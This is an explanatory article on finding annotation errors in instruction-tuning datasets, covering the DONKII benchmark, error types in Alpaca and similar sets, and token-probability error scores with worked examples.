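# Finding annotation errors in instruction-tuning data with generative models

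## Instruction-tuning data and the search for wrong annotations

A pretrained large language model has learned to continue text from a very large body of general writing. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples that pair an instruction with an answer, after which it can follow many instructions that were not among the examples. Instruction-tuning datasets can contain millions of examples, and some of the answers are wrong. Annotation error detection (AED) methods pick out examples likely to contain such errors so that people can check, correct or remove them. Researchers developed these methods over three decades, almost entirely on datasets with short, fixed labels. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for testing them on instruction-tuning data and found that errors in the data sometimes carry over directly into the trained model's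 answers.

### How a model learns from one instance

An instance is one training example, consisting of an instruction, an optional input and an output. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) includes an instance whose instruction asks for the length of a word and its number of vowels. The input is "hello", and the output is "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

Software first splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model receives the instruction and the input and computes a probability for every token that could come first in the output. For the second position, it also receives the dataset's first token, even if it gave a different token a higher probability, and the process continues in this way to the end of the output. The token probability is the probability that the model gives, at each position, to the token the dataset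 has there. In the example above, a model that can count might give the "5" a probability of 0.9. If the dataset had a "7" there instead, the token probability might be 0.05.

Training raises these probabilities by lowering a quantity called the loss. For an output of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L,

loss = −(1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L).

A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum of negative logarithms, and a token with probability 0.05 adds about 3.0, roughly 28 times as much. After each small batch of instances, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly. Wang and colleagues counted only the output in the loss, so their model was trained to produce the answer but not the question.

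An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues trained for two epochs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained the first stage of its InstructGPT models for 16 because people preferred the answers of models trained longer, even though the loss on held-out data stopped improving after the first epoch. Anyone who keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from each epoch can run an instance through all of them and see how its token probabilities changed. This history helps find errors because a model trained repeatedly on the same answers begins to memorise them, including the wrong ones, and by the last epoch it may give a wrong answer as high a probability as a right one.

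### Three origins of instruction data

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sort instruction datasets by the source of their instances: older datasets that researchers converted, people who wrote them for the purpose, or a language model. The typical faults differ by source.

Researchers first built instruction-tuning data by converting older datasets. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), which uses templates for this conversion. For example, an older dataset on logical inference might hold a premise, a hypothesis and a label of 0, 1 or 2. One template puts the two sentences into a question asking whether the second is true if the first is, and a matching template turns the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". At the time of the paper, P3 had 2,073 such prompts for 177 datasets, about twelve for each, and a single record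 normally goes through several of them. A wrong label in the old dataset therefore appears in several instances with different wording.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is larger and was built through a more elaborate process. Its 1,616 tasks came from 88 contributors, who drew on public datasets, by-products of crowdsourcing projects and small synthetic problems such as comparing numbers. Each task has a written definition and an average of about 3,100 instances, for a total of about five million. An automatic test checked for missing fields, duplicate instances and lopsided labels. One or two other experts then reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers commented on the instructions for the English tasks. Most of this effort went into making the instructions clear enough for an average reader, and wrong outputs could still get through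 among the thousands in each task.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found errors in both Super-NaturalInstructions and P3. One Super-NaturalInstructions instance asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and gives "Yes" as the answer, although the sentences describe different stock indices, one up 3 points and the other up 6. In P3, they found empty outputs, outputs with factual or severe spelling errors, and questions whose supporting passage was missing because an earlier processing step had cut the prompt short. The P3 paper's own training run cut inputs at 1,024 tokens, which is short enough to cut off the end of a long article. A mistake in a template or conversion script affects every record that passes through it, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors in converted datasets often affected a large share of a task's instances.

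Human-written data is more expensive and scarcer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write model answers, partly to prompts from customers and partly to prompts that the contractors made up. The training set contained about 13,000 prompts. The obvious risk is misreading, because contractors saw only the text of a customer's prompt and had to infer what the customer wanted. They skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that a contractor's reading could still differ from the customer's intention. Contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so an answer that met the training standard could fail the evaluation standard. They agreed with one another in about 73% of their judgements. The number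 of wrong answers among the 13,000 is unknown, and DONKII includes no human-written dataset that would help to estimate it.

The third origin is a language model. Wang and colleagues began Self-Instruct with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, they prompted GPT-3 with six instructions from this set and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 generated new instructions, then an input and an output for each. Filters removed instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones or mentioned images or graphs, and outputs that repeated the input, but no filter checked whether an answer was correct. The resulting dataset had about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 instances.

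Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, simplified the method and used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 instances for less than $500. Volunteers later began correcting them, and the *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists the errors they found. The generating model could not open web pages or see pictures, but it wrote answers as if it could. One instruction asks for a summary of a BBC article and gives only its URL; the output is an invented paragraph about protests in Belarus. Another output converts 25 metres into 25 kilometres. The instruction to calculate the area of a 4 by 5 centimetre rectangle has no output. Some instances run two tasks together. The answer to a question about investing in stocks, for example, ends with an unrelated exercise on nouns, numbered 18. Taori and colleagues had the model write 20 instructions at a time to save money,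 and the number suggests that the exercise came from the same batch.

The card also includes an estimate that about 80% of Alpaca's mathematics problems have wrong answers, but doesn't explain how it was made. Wang and colleagues better documented the check of their own data. They randomly selected 200 instructions and one instance for each, and one of them judged every part.

| Question about the instance | Yes |
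|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all the parts valid? | 54% |

Of the outputs, 42% were unacceptable, and 46% of the instances had a fault somewhere. The sample is small, and sampling error alone puts the share of fully valid instances anywhere from about 47% to 61%. There was only one judge, so we can't tell how often a second would have agreed. The instances were generated by the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, so the figure should not be used as an estimate of Alpaca's error rate, still less of the error rate in data from current models. Wang and colleagues did not think the faults ruined the data, since many of the bad instances were partly correct or at least in the right format. Training GPT-3 on the whole set raised its score on unfamiliar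 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers.

### Error detection on labelled data

AED was developed on tidier data. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) starts from a finished dataset in which every instance has one label, and defines the task as finding the labels that are probably incorrect or inconsistent. For example, in CoNLL-2003, a widely used collection of news text with marked names, the South African city of Durban is labelled "person". Several well-known datasets have error rates of around 2%, and some exceed 5%. These rates are far below what Wang and colleagues found in their model-written data.

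At rates like these, reading everything is a poor use of an annotator's time. Usually, a detector ranks the instances from most to least suspect, and people check them in that order. They correct or remove each instance, or leave it alone if the detector was wrong. If the same confusion keeps turning up, they may rewrite the annotation guidelines. Errors that the detector misses stay in the dataset, and many false alarms waste the checkers' time.

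Error detectors are either flaggers, which mark each instance as an error or not, or scorers, which give each instance an error score that is higher for more suspect instances. With a scorer, a team with time for 500 checks can check the 500 instances with the highest scores, and anyone who needs a yes or no can set a threshold. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose to work with scorers for this reason.

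Klie and colleagues group the existing methods into six families:

- Variation-based methods look for the same or similar text under different labels and treat the rarer label as suspect.
- Model-based methods train a classifier on the dataset and pick out labels that disagree with its predictions or receive a low probability from it.
- Training-dynamics methods record how the model's predictions for each instance change in the course of training, and pick out the instances that it learns late or badly.
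- Vector-space methods turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and look for instances whose labels do not fit their surroundings.
- Ensemble methods pool several models or detectors, for instance by flagging an instance when most of the models disagree with its label.
- Rule-based methods rely on hand-written conditions that a valid annotation must meet, such as a list of impossible sequences of word classes.

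In practice, no clean copy of the data is available, so a detector's model has to learn from the same flawed labels it will help to check. The model may memorise a wrong label and reproduce it. Model-based methods get around this with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, examine the tenth, and repeat until every part has been examined. When Klie and colleagues skipped cross-validation, most model-based methods found far fewer of the errors.

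Cross-validation does not help find common mistakes. Klie and colleagues grouped the errors in CoNLL-2003 by how many of 16 methods caught them. Inconsistent labels, mostly sports teams marked sometimes as places and sometimes as organisations, made up about half of the errors caught by at least eight methods, but about three quarters of those caught by fewer than four. These labels were so frequent that a model was unlikely to flag them as unusual. A faulty template that spoils most of a task's instances should cause the same difficulty.

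### Why methods that watch training carried over

Most of the six families depend on labels that recur. Variation-based methods need the same text to appear repeatedly under a few labels, but free-text answers are seldom identical. Comparing a prediction with the given label also fails, because a model asked to write a story will almost never reproduce the one in the dataset, so every instance would count as a disagreement. The vector-space methods in the survey need classes to compare, and hand-written rules would have to cover thousands of unrelated tasks.

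Training-dynamics methods are much less demanding. The simplest, from *Dataset Cartography* (2020), averages the probability that a classifier gives to an instance's assigned label across training epochs. Instances with a low average are hard to learn and may be mislabelled. The average includes early epochs, before the model has memorised much, and computing it takes little more effort than training the model once. Ordinary training of a generative model already produces the probabilities needed, since the loss is computed from the probabilities of the dataset's own tokens.

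Methods of this kind also did well on classification tasks, where Klie and colleagues judged them to be as good as model-based ones or better, with no need for cross-validation. On average, though, the averaging method from *Dataset Cartography* did slightly worse than its closest model-based relative, which scores an instance by the probability that a cross-validated classifier gives to its label. Across their nine datasets, it reached 0.36 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.41 for the model-based method. The model-based method could also be applied to generated text, but it would need ten times as many training runs. A single fine-tuning run for Alpaca took three hours on eight high-end processors, so ten-fold cross-validation would have taken more than a day.

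Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave much the same reasons for choosing training dynamics: the methods had done well before, were fairly easy to adapt and needed little computation. They left the other families of methods to future work, so the case for training dynamics rested at that point on classification results and convenience, without a comparison on free text. In the older work, Klie and colleagues call a label incorrect when a unique true label exists and the dataset has a different one. The premise of a unique true label did not carry over to instruction data, because an instruction to write a story, for example, has no unique true answer.

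## What counts as an error when the output is free text

An annotation error in instruction data is a fault in an instance that makes its output wrong for its instruction, or that makes the instruction impossible to carry out as given. The instruction and output must be judged together, because "Yes" is right or wrong only as an answer to a particular question, and a fluent output may answer an instruction that nobody could have carried out. People still disagree about what counts as an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues remark that the answer is not obvious for instruction data, and their own annotators sometimes disagreed substantially, even though they were a small group with similar backgrounds.

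### Instances that look wrong but are not

Valid variation means differences between outputs that are all acceptable answers to the same instruction. The idea comes from labelled data, where *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that arises from difficult cases, subjective judgement or items with several plausible answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. 82 said that it follows, 17 that the text leaves it open, and one that the text contradicts it. The 17 have a reasonable case, since electronics might be an exception to the general pattern. The single vote for contradiction is harder to defend, but the count alone doesn't show whether that person made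 a mistake or had a reason.

Longer answers leave more room for such differences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared two answers to the same prompt. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Among the disagreements the researchers examined by hand, length played a part in 38% and 44%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is an error. The percentages describe preferences, so they don't show how often both answers were acceptable.

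The shorter necklace answer begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference, which is true but unhelpful to some readers. A team may want to drop such an output from a training set to improve the set's quality, but an unhelpful output is an error only if it doesn't do what the instruction says. In DONKII, code for calculating an average counts as an error when the instruction asks for the average itself, even if the code works.

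Other instances are hard but correct. One instruction in Alpaca asks for two deserts in the Sahara, and the output names the Great Western Erg and the Great Eastern Erg. Few people would think of these, and a model may give them as low a probability as it gives a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, keep difficulty and carelessness apart by splitting the error in an observed label into three parts:

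error = difficulty of the item + lasting tendency of the annotator + momentary slip.

In this model, difficulty makes mistakes more likely but is not itself a mistake. Separating the two requires labels from several people for the same items. An instruction dataset usually has only one output per instruction, so the dataset alone is not enough to separate them.

### Six kinds of fault

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted the errors in DONKII into six categories. The examples below come from Alpaca and Super-NaturalInstructions.

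| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Wrong, missing or ungrammatical outputs, and outputs that do a different task | A science question has options A to D, and the output is "1" |
| Facts and mathematics | False or time-dependent statements and wrong arithmetic | The output gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, but it is 6.8 |
| Noise | Stray text in the instruction, input or output | An instruction to write an essay on public transport has the input "No input required." |
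| Underspecified input | Missing or unclear information that the task needs | The instruction is to sort ten fruits into three categories, without naming the categories |
| Wrong modality | Tasks that need images, tables or tools such as a web browser | The instruction is to plan a marketing campaign around a photo, but the input has only a placeholder for the photo |
| Formatting | Damaged text, such as missing spaces | The output contains "I decide togotothe tidepool" |

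The list omits toxicity, hallucination and safety, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues thought needed more specialised work. They also told annotators to ignore differences that were only in layout, such as hyphens in place of commas, so the formatting category is for damaged text.

Noise fits the definition least well. The essay on public transport may be good, and a reader can carry out the instruction despite the stray words in the input. Under the annotation guidelines, annotators should judge an instance by its output alone, but they should also prefer an empty input to one that contains "NoInput". Noise accounts for 77 of the 146 marked errors in the Alpaca part of the benchmark. Some of it is in the output, such as a repeated instruction. Where it is only in the input, a detector that examines the output may have nothing to find.

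### Hard cases for the definition

Some answers go out of date. One Alpaca instance gives the average salary of a customer service developer as about $74,508, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues list it under facts because the figure changes over time. For the same reason, in their guidelines they prefer a question about the 46th president of the United States to one about the current president. *AutoData* (2026) is more lenient. Its prompt for finding factual errors in pre-training documents with a Gemini model excludes statements that were once true, unless they are clearly wrong today. The difference makes sense because an old news article can remain a good record of its year, while an instance about the current president trains a model to give the same name to later users. Under the definition used here, the output becomes an error when the president changes, so a marked error needs a date.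 Adding the date to the instruction would remove the problem.

Even careful annotators can make mistakes about fixed facts. The DONKII guidelines include a question about the most popular song released in 2020 so far. They accept "Blinding Lights" and reject "The Box" on the grounds that it came out in 2019. But "Blinding Lights" came out in November 2019, so the accepted answer is wrong for the same reason.

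Whether a request to summarise a web page is faulty depends on the model being trained. The guidelines assume a text-only model without tools, such as GPT-3 or Llama. One Alpaca instance asks for a summary of a *New York Times* article and gives its address. A text-only model can't do this, but a model with a browser could open the page. The output would still be wrong, because the model that wrote it never saw the article, and training on it would teach a model with a browser to answer without opening the page. Repairing the instance for such a model would require a real summary, preferably with the step of opening the page. Another instance gives the address of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence, and its output is a general description of the subject. That could pass as a summary, so the instance might be acceptable for a model with a browser. Of the 146 errors marked in the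 Alpaca part, 29 are in the wrong-modality category, and a team training a model with tools would need to recheck all 29.

A poor instruction can also have a sound answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues judge only the output because they did not know whether such pairs help or harm training. An instance with the number 18 inside the instruction is therefore as good as one with the number in a separate input field. But if the instruction says only to process a list of four numbers and output the results, nobody can tell what the user wants, and the instance is faulty whatever its output.

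The fruit example is harder to judge. Its output puts bananas, apples, pineapples, plums and cherries in the first category, peaches, grapes and watermelons in the second, and mangoes and oranges in the third. Every fruit appears once, so the output literally does the task. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing information rather than make it up. Someone who wants an assistant to choose a sensible grouping could reasonably disagree and accept the instruction. Even then, the output would be poor because it separates peaches from plums and cherries for no visible reason.

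### Why low probability is weaker evidence in free text

On labelled data, a low probability for the given label is good evidence of an error. The inference has three premises:

1. Exactly one label is right.
2. The probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so a low probability for the given label means that the model prefers another.
3. The model has learned enough from the mostly correct data that the label it prefers is usually right.

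With three labels, a probability of 0.05 for the given one leaves 0.95 for the other two, so at least one of them has 0.475 or more. That label is more than nine times as likely under the model as the given one.

When the output is free text, more than one answer can be right. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. If a question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, "whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" are both reasonable, but any probability the model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". This can make a wrong answer more probable than a right one. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

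A low probability for the dataset's token also no longer means that some other token is much more likely. At each position, a language model divides its probability among tens of thousands of tokens. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the dataset's token has a probability of 0.05, the only guarantee is that some other token has a probability of at least about 0.00002. The remaining 0.95 may be spread thinly over synonyms.

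These small losses multiply over a whole output, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. Take a correct answer of twenty tokens in which every token has a probability of 0.8:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

The answer has no errors, and the model gave every token a high probability, yet almost 99% of the probability lies on other outputs. Real training data can have even lower probabilities. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokens in a set of mathematics solutions had an average probability of 71% under the model being trained. Text that the model generated itself averaged only 76%. At that average, the probability of a twenty-token answer can't exceed about 0.004, even when the model generated the answer itself.

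*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings can't change a model's choice in a multiple-choice test if all the strings outside the listed options together have less probability than the gap between the two leading options. A classification prompt can come close to meeting this condition by steering the model towards the permitted labels. But an instruction dataset lists only one output per instruction, and nearly all the probability is on other outputs.

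Averaging the token probabilities stops long answers from looking suspect merely because they are long, but it can hide a local error. Suppose that 19 tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.9 and one wrong number has 0.05. The average is about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.8 of the correct answer above, so the wrong answer looks less suspect. The Alpaca answer that miscalculates the mean of five numbers contains an error of this kind. It correctly adds the numbers to 34 and fails only when it divides by 5. It also gives the wrong result, 6.4, twice, first as the answer and then at the end of the working. The model will probably assign the second "6.4" a high probability because the first is already in its context.

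One possible remedy is to consider how uncertain the model was at each position. Entropy measures this:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many share it. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, give the example of an answer that contains the word "essentially" and ends in a number. "Essentially" has a low probability because "basically" or "roughly" would do as well, and its entropy is high. At the number, the entropy is low, so a low probability there suggests a real mistake. Wang, Gu and colleagues likewise observed that low-entropy tokens are often nouns and numbers, where factual errors tend to sit.

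Low entropy does not show that an unlikely token is an error either. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confident conflict" for a token with low probability and low entropy, where the model assigns most of the probability to something else. In the paper's example, the training data contains "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball", and both can be right for the same object. Diao and colleagues trained on 19,000 mathematics answers that they had selected for correctness, so confident conflicts in such data are unlikely to come mostly from wrong answers.

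These entropy methods were built to decide how strongly a model should learn from each token, and that goal can conflict with error detection. When Yu and colleagues inserted noise into training text, a ranking by low probability placed about 40% of the noisy tokens in its top tenth. Their combined measure placed only 26% there. This was an improvement for them because they wanted training to ignore noise, but someone looking for noise would want more of it ranked near the top.

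The fault may also lie outside the output, which is the only part that token-probability scores cover. One Alpaca instruction is to write a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand, but the input contains only the words "The article". In the output, rescuers have freed 63 bears. A model could not have predicted that number from the instruction, so the missing article may result in a low probability for the number. But a correct summary of an unfamiliar article might contain equally surprising details, and the fruit example need not contain any surprising words.

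### Using explanations to tell error from variation

People can give reasons for an answer and later reconsider them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure based on this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators each labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

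In one pair, the premise says that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis says that their presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, and three later upheld their own explanations. One annotator had also chosen entailment, with an explanation about a speaker who does not understand, but neither sentence contains such a speaker. All four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it, so entailment counts as an error.

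The rule is less convincing for another pair. In the premise, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and in the hypothesis they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected this reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error if judged by the annotator who chose it, but valid if judged by a majority of the others. Weber-Genzel and colleagues relied on annotators' judgements of their own reasons and left the use of other people's judgements to later work.

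By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The team drew its sentence pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary data. Removing the errors left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so valid variation remained.

In the same data, valid variation weakens probability scores even with only three labels. The team ranked the labels with several detectors and measured each ranking's average precision, which is higher when errors are near the top. Random order scored 14.7%. Averaging a small classifier's probabilities over training, as in *Dataset Cartography*, scored 22.8%, and GPT-4 scored 31.3%. GPT-4 had an advantage because it saw the explanations and the classifier did not. Counting how many of the four annotators had chosen a label did better than either, at 40.8%. Breaking ties in that count with the classifier's average probability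 raised the score to 50.4%, so the probabilities carried information that the votes lacked.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect the procedure to work for other tasks but tried it only on English natural language inference. It would have to change for instruction data, because the rule depends on authors who can reconsider their own work, and a language model wrote Alpaca's outputs. Other people would have to write and judge the explanations, and the newspaper example shows that their verdict may differ from an author's. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, offer a useful test for these judges, although they developed it for labels of emotion and morality. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. For free text, a judge could ask whether sound reasoning leads from the instruction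 to the output, even if they would have written something else.

Long outputs would also need checking in parts. An annotator might explain that an answer adds the numbers and divides by how many there are, and a judge might accept this without noticing that the answer gives 34 divided by 5 as 6.4. Explaining each claim or step separately would make the mistake harder to miss. Annotators would also need a way to record that an instruction can't be carried out. Annotators in *VariErr NLI* could answer "I don't know", and did so 331 times, but the team dropped these answers before the second round. In instruction data, such answers could point to a missing article or an unreadable image. To assess them, the judges would have to know the date and the tools of the model to be trained.

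Even then, some cases would remain open. Xu and colleagues conclude from this work that annotators' reasons help to interpret disagreement but do not fully separate error from variation. Annotation time is a more immediate obstacle. Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the 500 sentence pairs, or roughly 20 minutes per pair across all four. At that rate, the 52,000 instances in Alpaca would take about 17,000 hours, and most instructions need more thought than a choice among three labels. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) have language models write and judge the explanations instead, but only for natural language inference.

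## Scoring an instance by the probability of its tokens

Weber-Genzel and colleagues derived four error scores from the token probabilities that ordinary training produces. They computed each score by reducing an instance's output tokens to one number per epoch and averaging these numbers over all epochs.

### The four scores

Suppose that an output has L tokens and that in a given epoch the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_L. At each position l, let rₗ be the probability of the best rival, the most probable token other than the one in the dataset. The scores for that epoch are:

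| Score | Formula for one epoch |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/L) Σ ln pₗ) |
| Negative mean probability | −(1/L) Σ pₗ |
| Negative minimum probability | −min pₗ |
| Margin | (1/L) Σ (rₗ − pₗ) |

The sums and the minimum run over all L positions. If the E epochs of a training run give the values s₁ to s_E, then

error score = (1/E) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_E).

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss. An output whose tokens all have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The minus signs in the next two rows make low probabilities count as suspect. The margin is close to −1 when the model is almost certain of the dataset's token, and close to 1 when it is almost certain of a different one.

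The scores differ most in how much a single low-probability token can affect them. In an output of L tokens, one token can change the mean probability by at most 1/L. Perplexity has no such limit, because −ln p grows without bound as p approaches zero. The minimum probability depends only on the least likely token.

### From one label to a sequence

The averaging over epochs comes from *Dataset Cartography*, where Swayamdipta and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels end up with low averages. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, and retrained the model. The flipped instances moved towards lower averages, and a simple classifier using only this average separated them perfectly from clean instances in a small balanced test. They had flipped only instances that were easy for the model, which probably made the errors easier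 to detect.

The result was less clear-cut on labels that nobody had flipped. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the same approach flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 instances. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged instances, and judged 76% of the flagged ones to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others. The 76% includes ambiguous cases, so some of it is valid variation rather than error.

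Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the margin score for images in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. Suppose a photograph of a bird has the label "dog". Training on that photograph pushes the model towards "dog", but training on correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird", so "bird" has the higher logit for much of the run. A logit is the raw number the model computes for each class before converting it to a probability. The margin score is the logit of the given label minus the highest other logit, averaged over epochs. In their version, a high score means a clean label.

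To set a cut-off, they gave some images the label of an invented class, which the model could learn only by memorising. They then flagged every real image whose margin was at or below the 99th percentile of the margins for these relabelled images. Zero would have been too high a cut-off, because on one dataset with 100 classes and 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had negative margins.

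Weber-Genzel and colleagues extend the margin from one label to a sequence by computing it at every position and averaging over the output. They use probabilities instead of logits and reverse the sign, so a high score marks an instance as suspect. The larger change is that a rival token may only be a synonym, whereas a rival class contradicts the label. The invented class also has no direct counterpart in text. Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't need a cut-off because they rank instances, but a team that wanted one could give some instances outputs taken from others and see how high they score.

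### A wrong digit against free wording

Suppose two outputs have ten tokens each and are scored with probabilities from a single epoch. Output A has one wrong digit, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05, while it assigns 0.85 to the correct digit. Each of A's other nine tokens has a probability of 0.9, and the most likely alternative has 0.05. Output B is correct but freely worded. Each of its tokens has a probability of 0.6, and the most likely alternative has 0.3.

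For output A:

- mean probability = (9 × 0.9 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.815
- perplexity = exp((9 × 0.105 + 2.996) / 10) ≈ 1.48
- margin = (9 × (0.05 − 0.9) + (0.85 − 0.05)) / 10 = −0.685

Output B is simpler, because its tokens are all alike.

| Measure | A (wrong digit) | B (correct) | Ranked as more suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.815 | 0.60 | B |
| Perplexity | 1.48 | 1.67 | B |
| Minimum probability | 0.05 | 0.60 | A |
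| Margin | −0.685 | −0.30 | B |

Only the minimum ranks A, the wrong answer, as more suspect than B. Even if the wrong digit had a probability of zero, A's mean would be 0.81, still higher than B's. Perplexity would rank A as more suspect only if the digit's probability fell below about 0.016. The margin at the wrong digit is 0.80, a strong sign of disagreement, but the nine confident tokens, each at −0.85, outweigh it in the average. Using logits would not help, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The average is then −2.32 for A and −0.69 for B, so B still ranks as more suspect.

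Longer outputs make the dilution worse. An output of one token, such as "Yes", has no dilution, because the mean and the minimum are the same number and the perplexity is 1 divided by it. The choice between these three scores therefore matters less for converted datasets than for Alpaca. Outputs average nine words in the P3 part of DONKII and six in the Super-NaturalInstructions part, both of which are converted datasets, compared with 44 in Alpaca.

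### Why the minimum can still do badly

The example is kind to the minimum, because B has no unlikely tokens. Real text usually has some. A correct answer may open in an unexpected way, or contain a surname or a well-chosen but rare adjective. Suppose that one token in 100 of correct text has a probability below 0.05, and that these tokens fall independently of one another. The chance that a correct output contains at least one is

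1 − 0.99^L,

which is about 10% for 10 tokens, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A ranking by the minimum will then tend to place long answers near the top, whether or not they are right.

The minimum also doesn't reflect how much of an output is unlikely. If an answer belongs to a different instruction, all of its tokens might have a probability of 0.2, but a correct answer of 100 tokens with one rare name at 0.03 would still look more suspect. The mean handles this case well. Faults that affect the whole output, such as a swapped answer or a reversed label, are common in converted datasets, which may partly explain why the mean did better than the minimum on average in the DONKII tests, even though it misses the wrong digit here.

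### Memorisation

All four scores rely on the model assigning a low probability to a wrong answer, which it stops doing once it has memorised that answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tracked this memorisation in small language models trained from scratch on sums of two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had a wrong result, with every digit different from the right one. For instance, the data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

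The model learned to add before it learned the errors. By step 4,000 of training, it predicted the right first digit for nearly all of the wrongly labelled sums, although it had never been trained on their right results. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong digits from the dataset, and by the end it reproduced almost all of them. A detector using the model from step 4,000 would have found the errors easily, but one using only the final model would have found almost none, because by then the wrong results were as predictable as the right ones.

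Averaging over epochs keeps some of the early evidence. Consider a wrong digit and a right one with these probabilities over five epochs:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Right digit | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The two are almost equal in the last epoch, but their averages are far apart. Perplexity gives even more weight to the early epochs. For a single token with probability p, perplexity is 1/p, so the wrong digit scores 50 in the first epoch and about 1.05 in the last. The first epoch contributes two thirds of the total.

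Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the effect of averaging across epochs by scoring the instances with the last epoch only. For the best combination of score and model size, average precision fell by 1.3 percentage points on P3, 3.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions and 1.2 on Alpaca. These drops are modest, so the final model's probabilities still contained most of the useful information in their runs.

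Another remedy is to score each instance with a model that never trained on it, as cross-validation does. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared the two remedies on images and tables and found that cross-validation did not consistently improve detection. The most reliable method in their tests averages each class's probability over all epochs, then computes the logit margin from the averages. The rival is therefore a class that the model favoured over the whole run, whereas in DONKII's margin the rival can change from epoch to epoch. Storing the averages is easy for ten classes, but text would require tens of thousands of probabilities for every position. In DONKII, however, the margin did worse than the mean probability.

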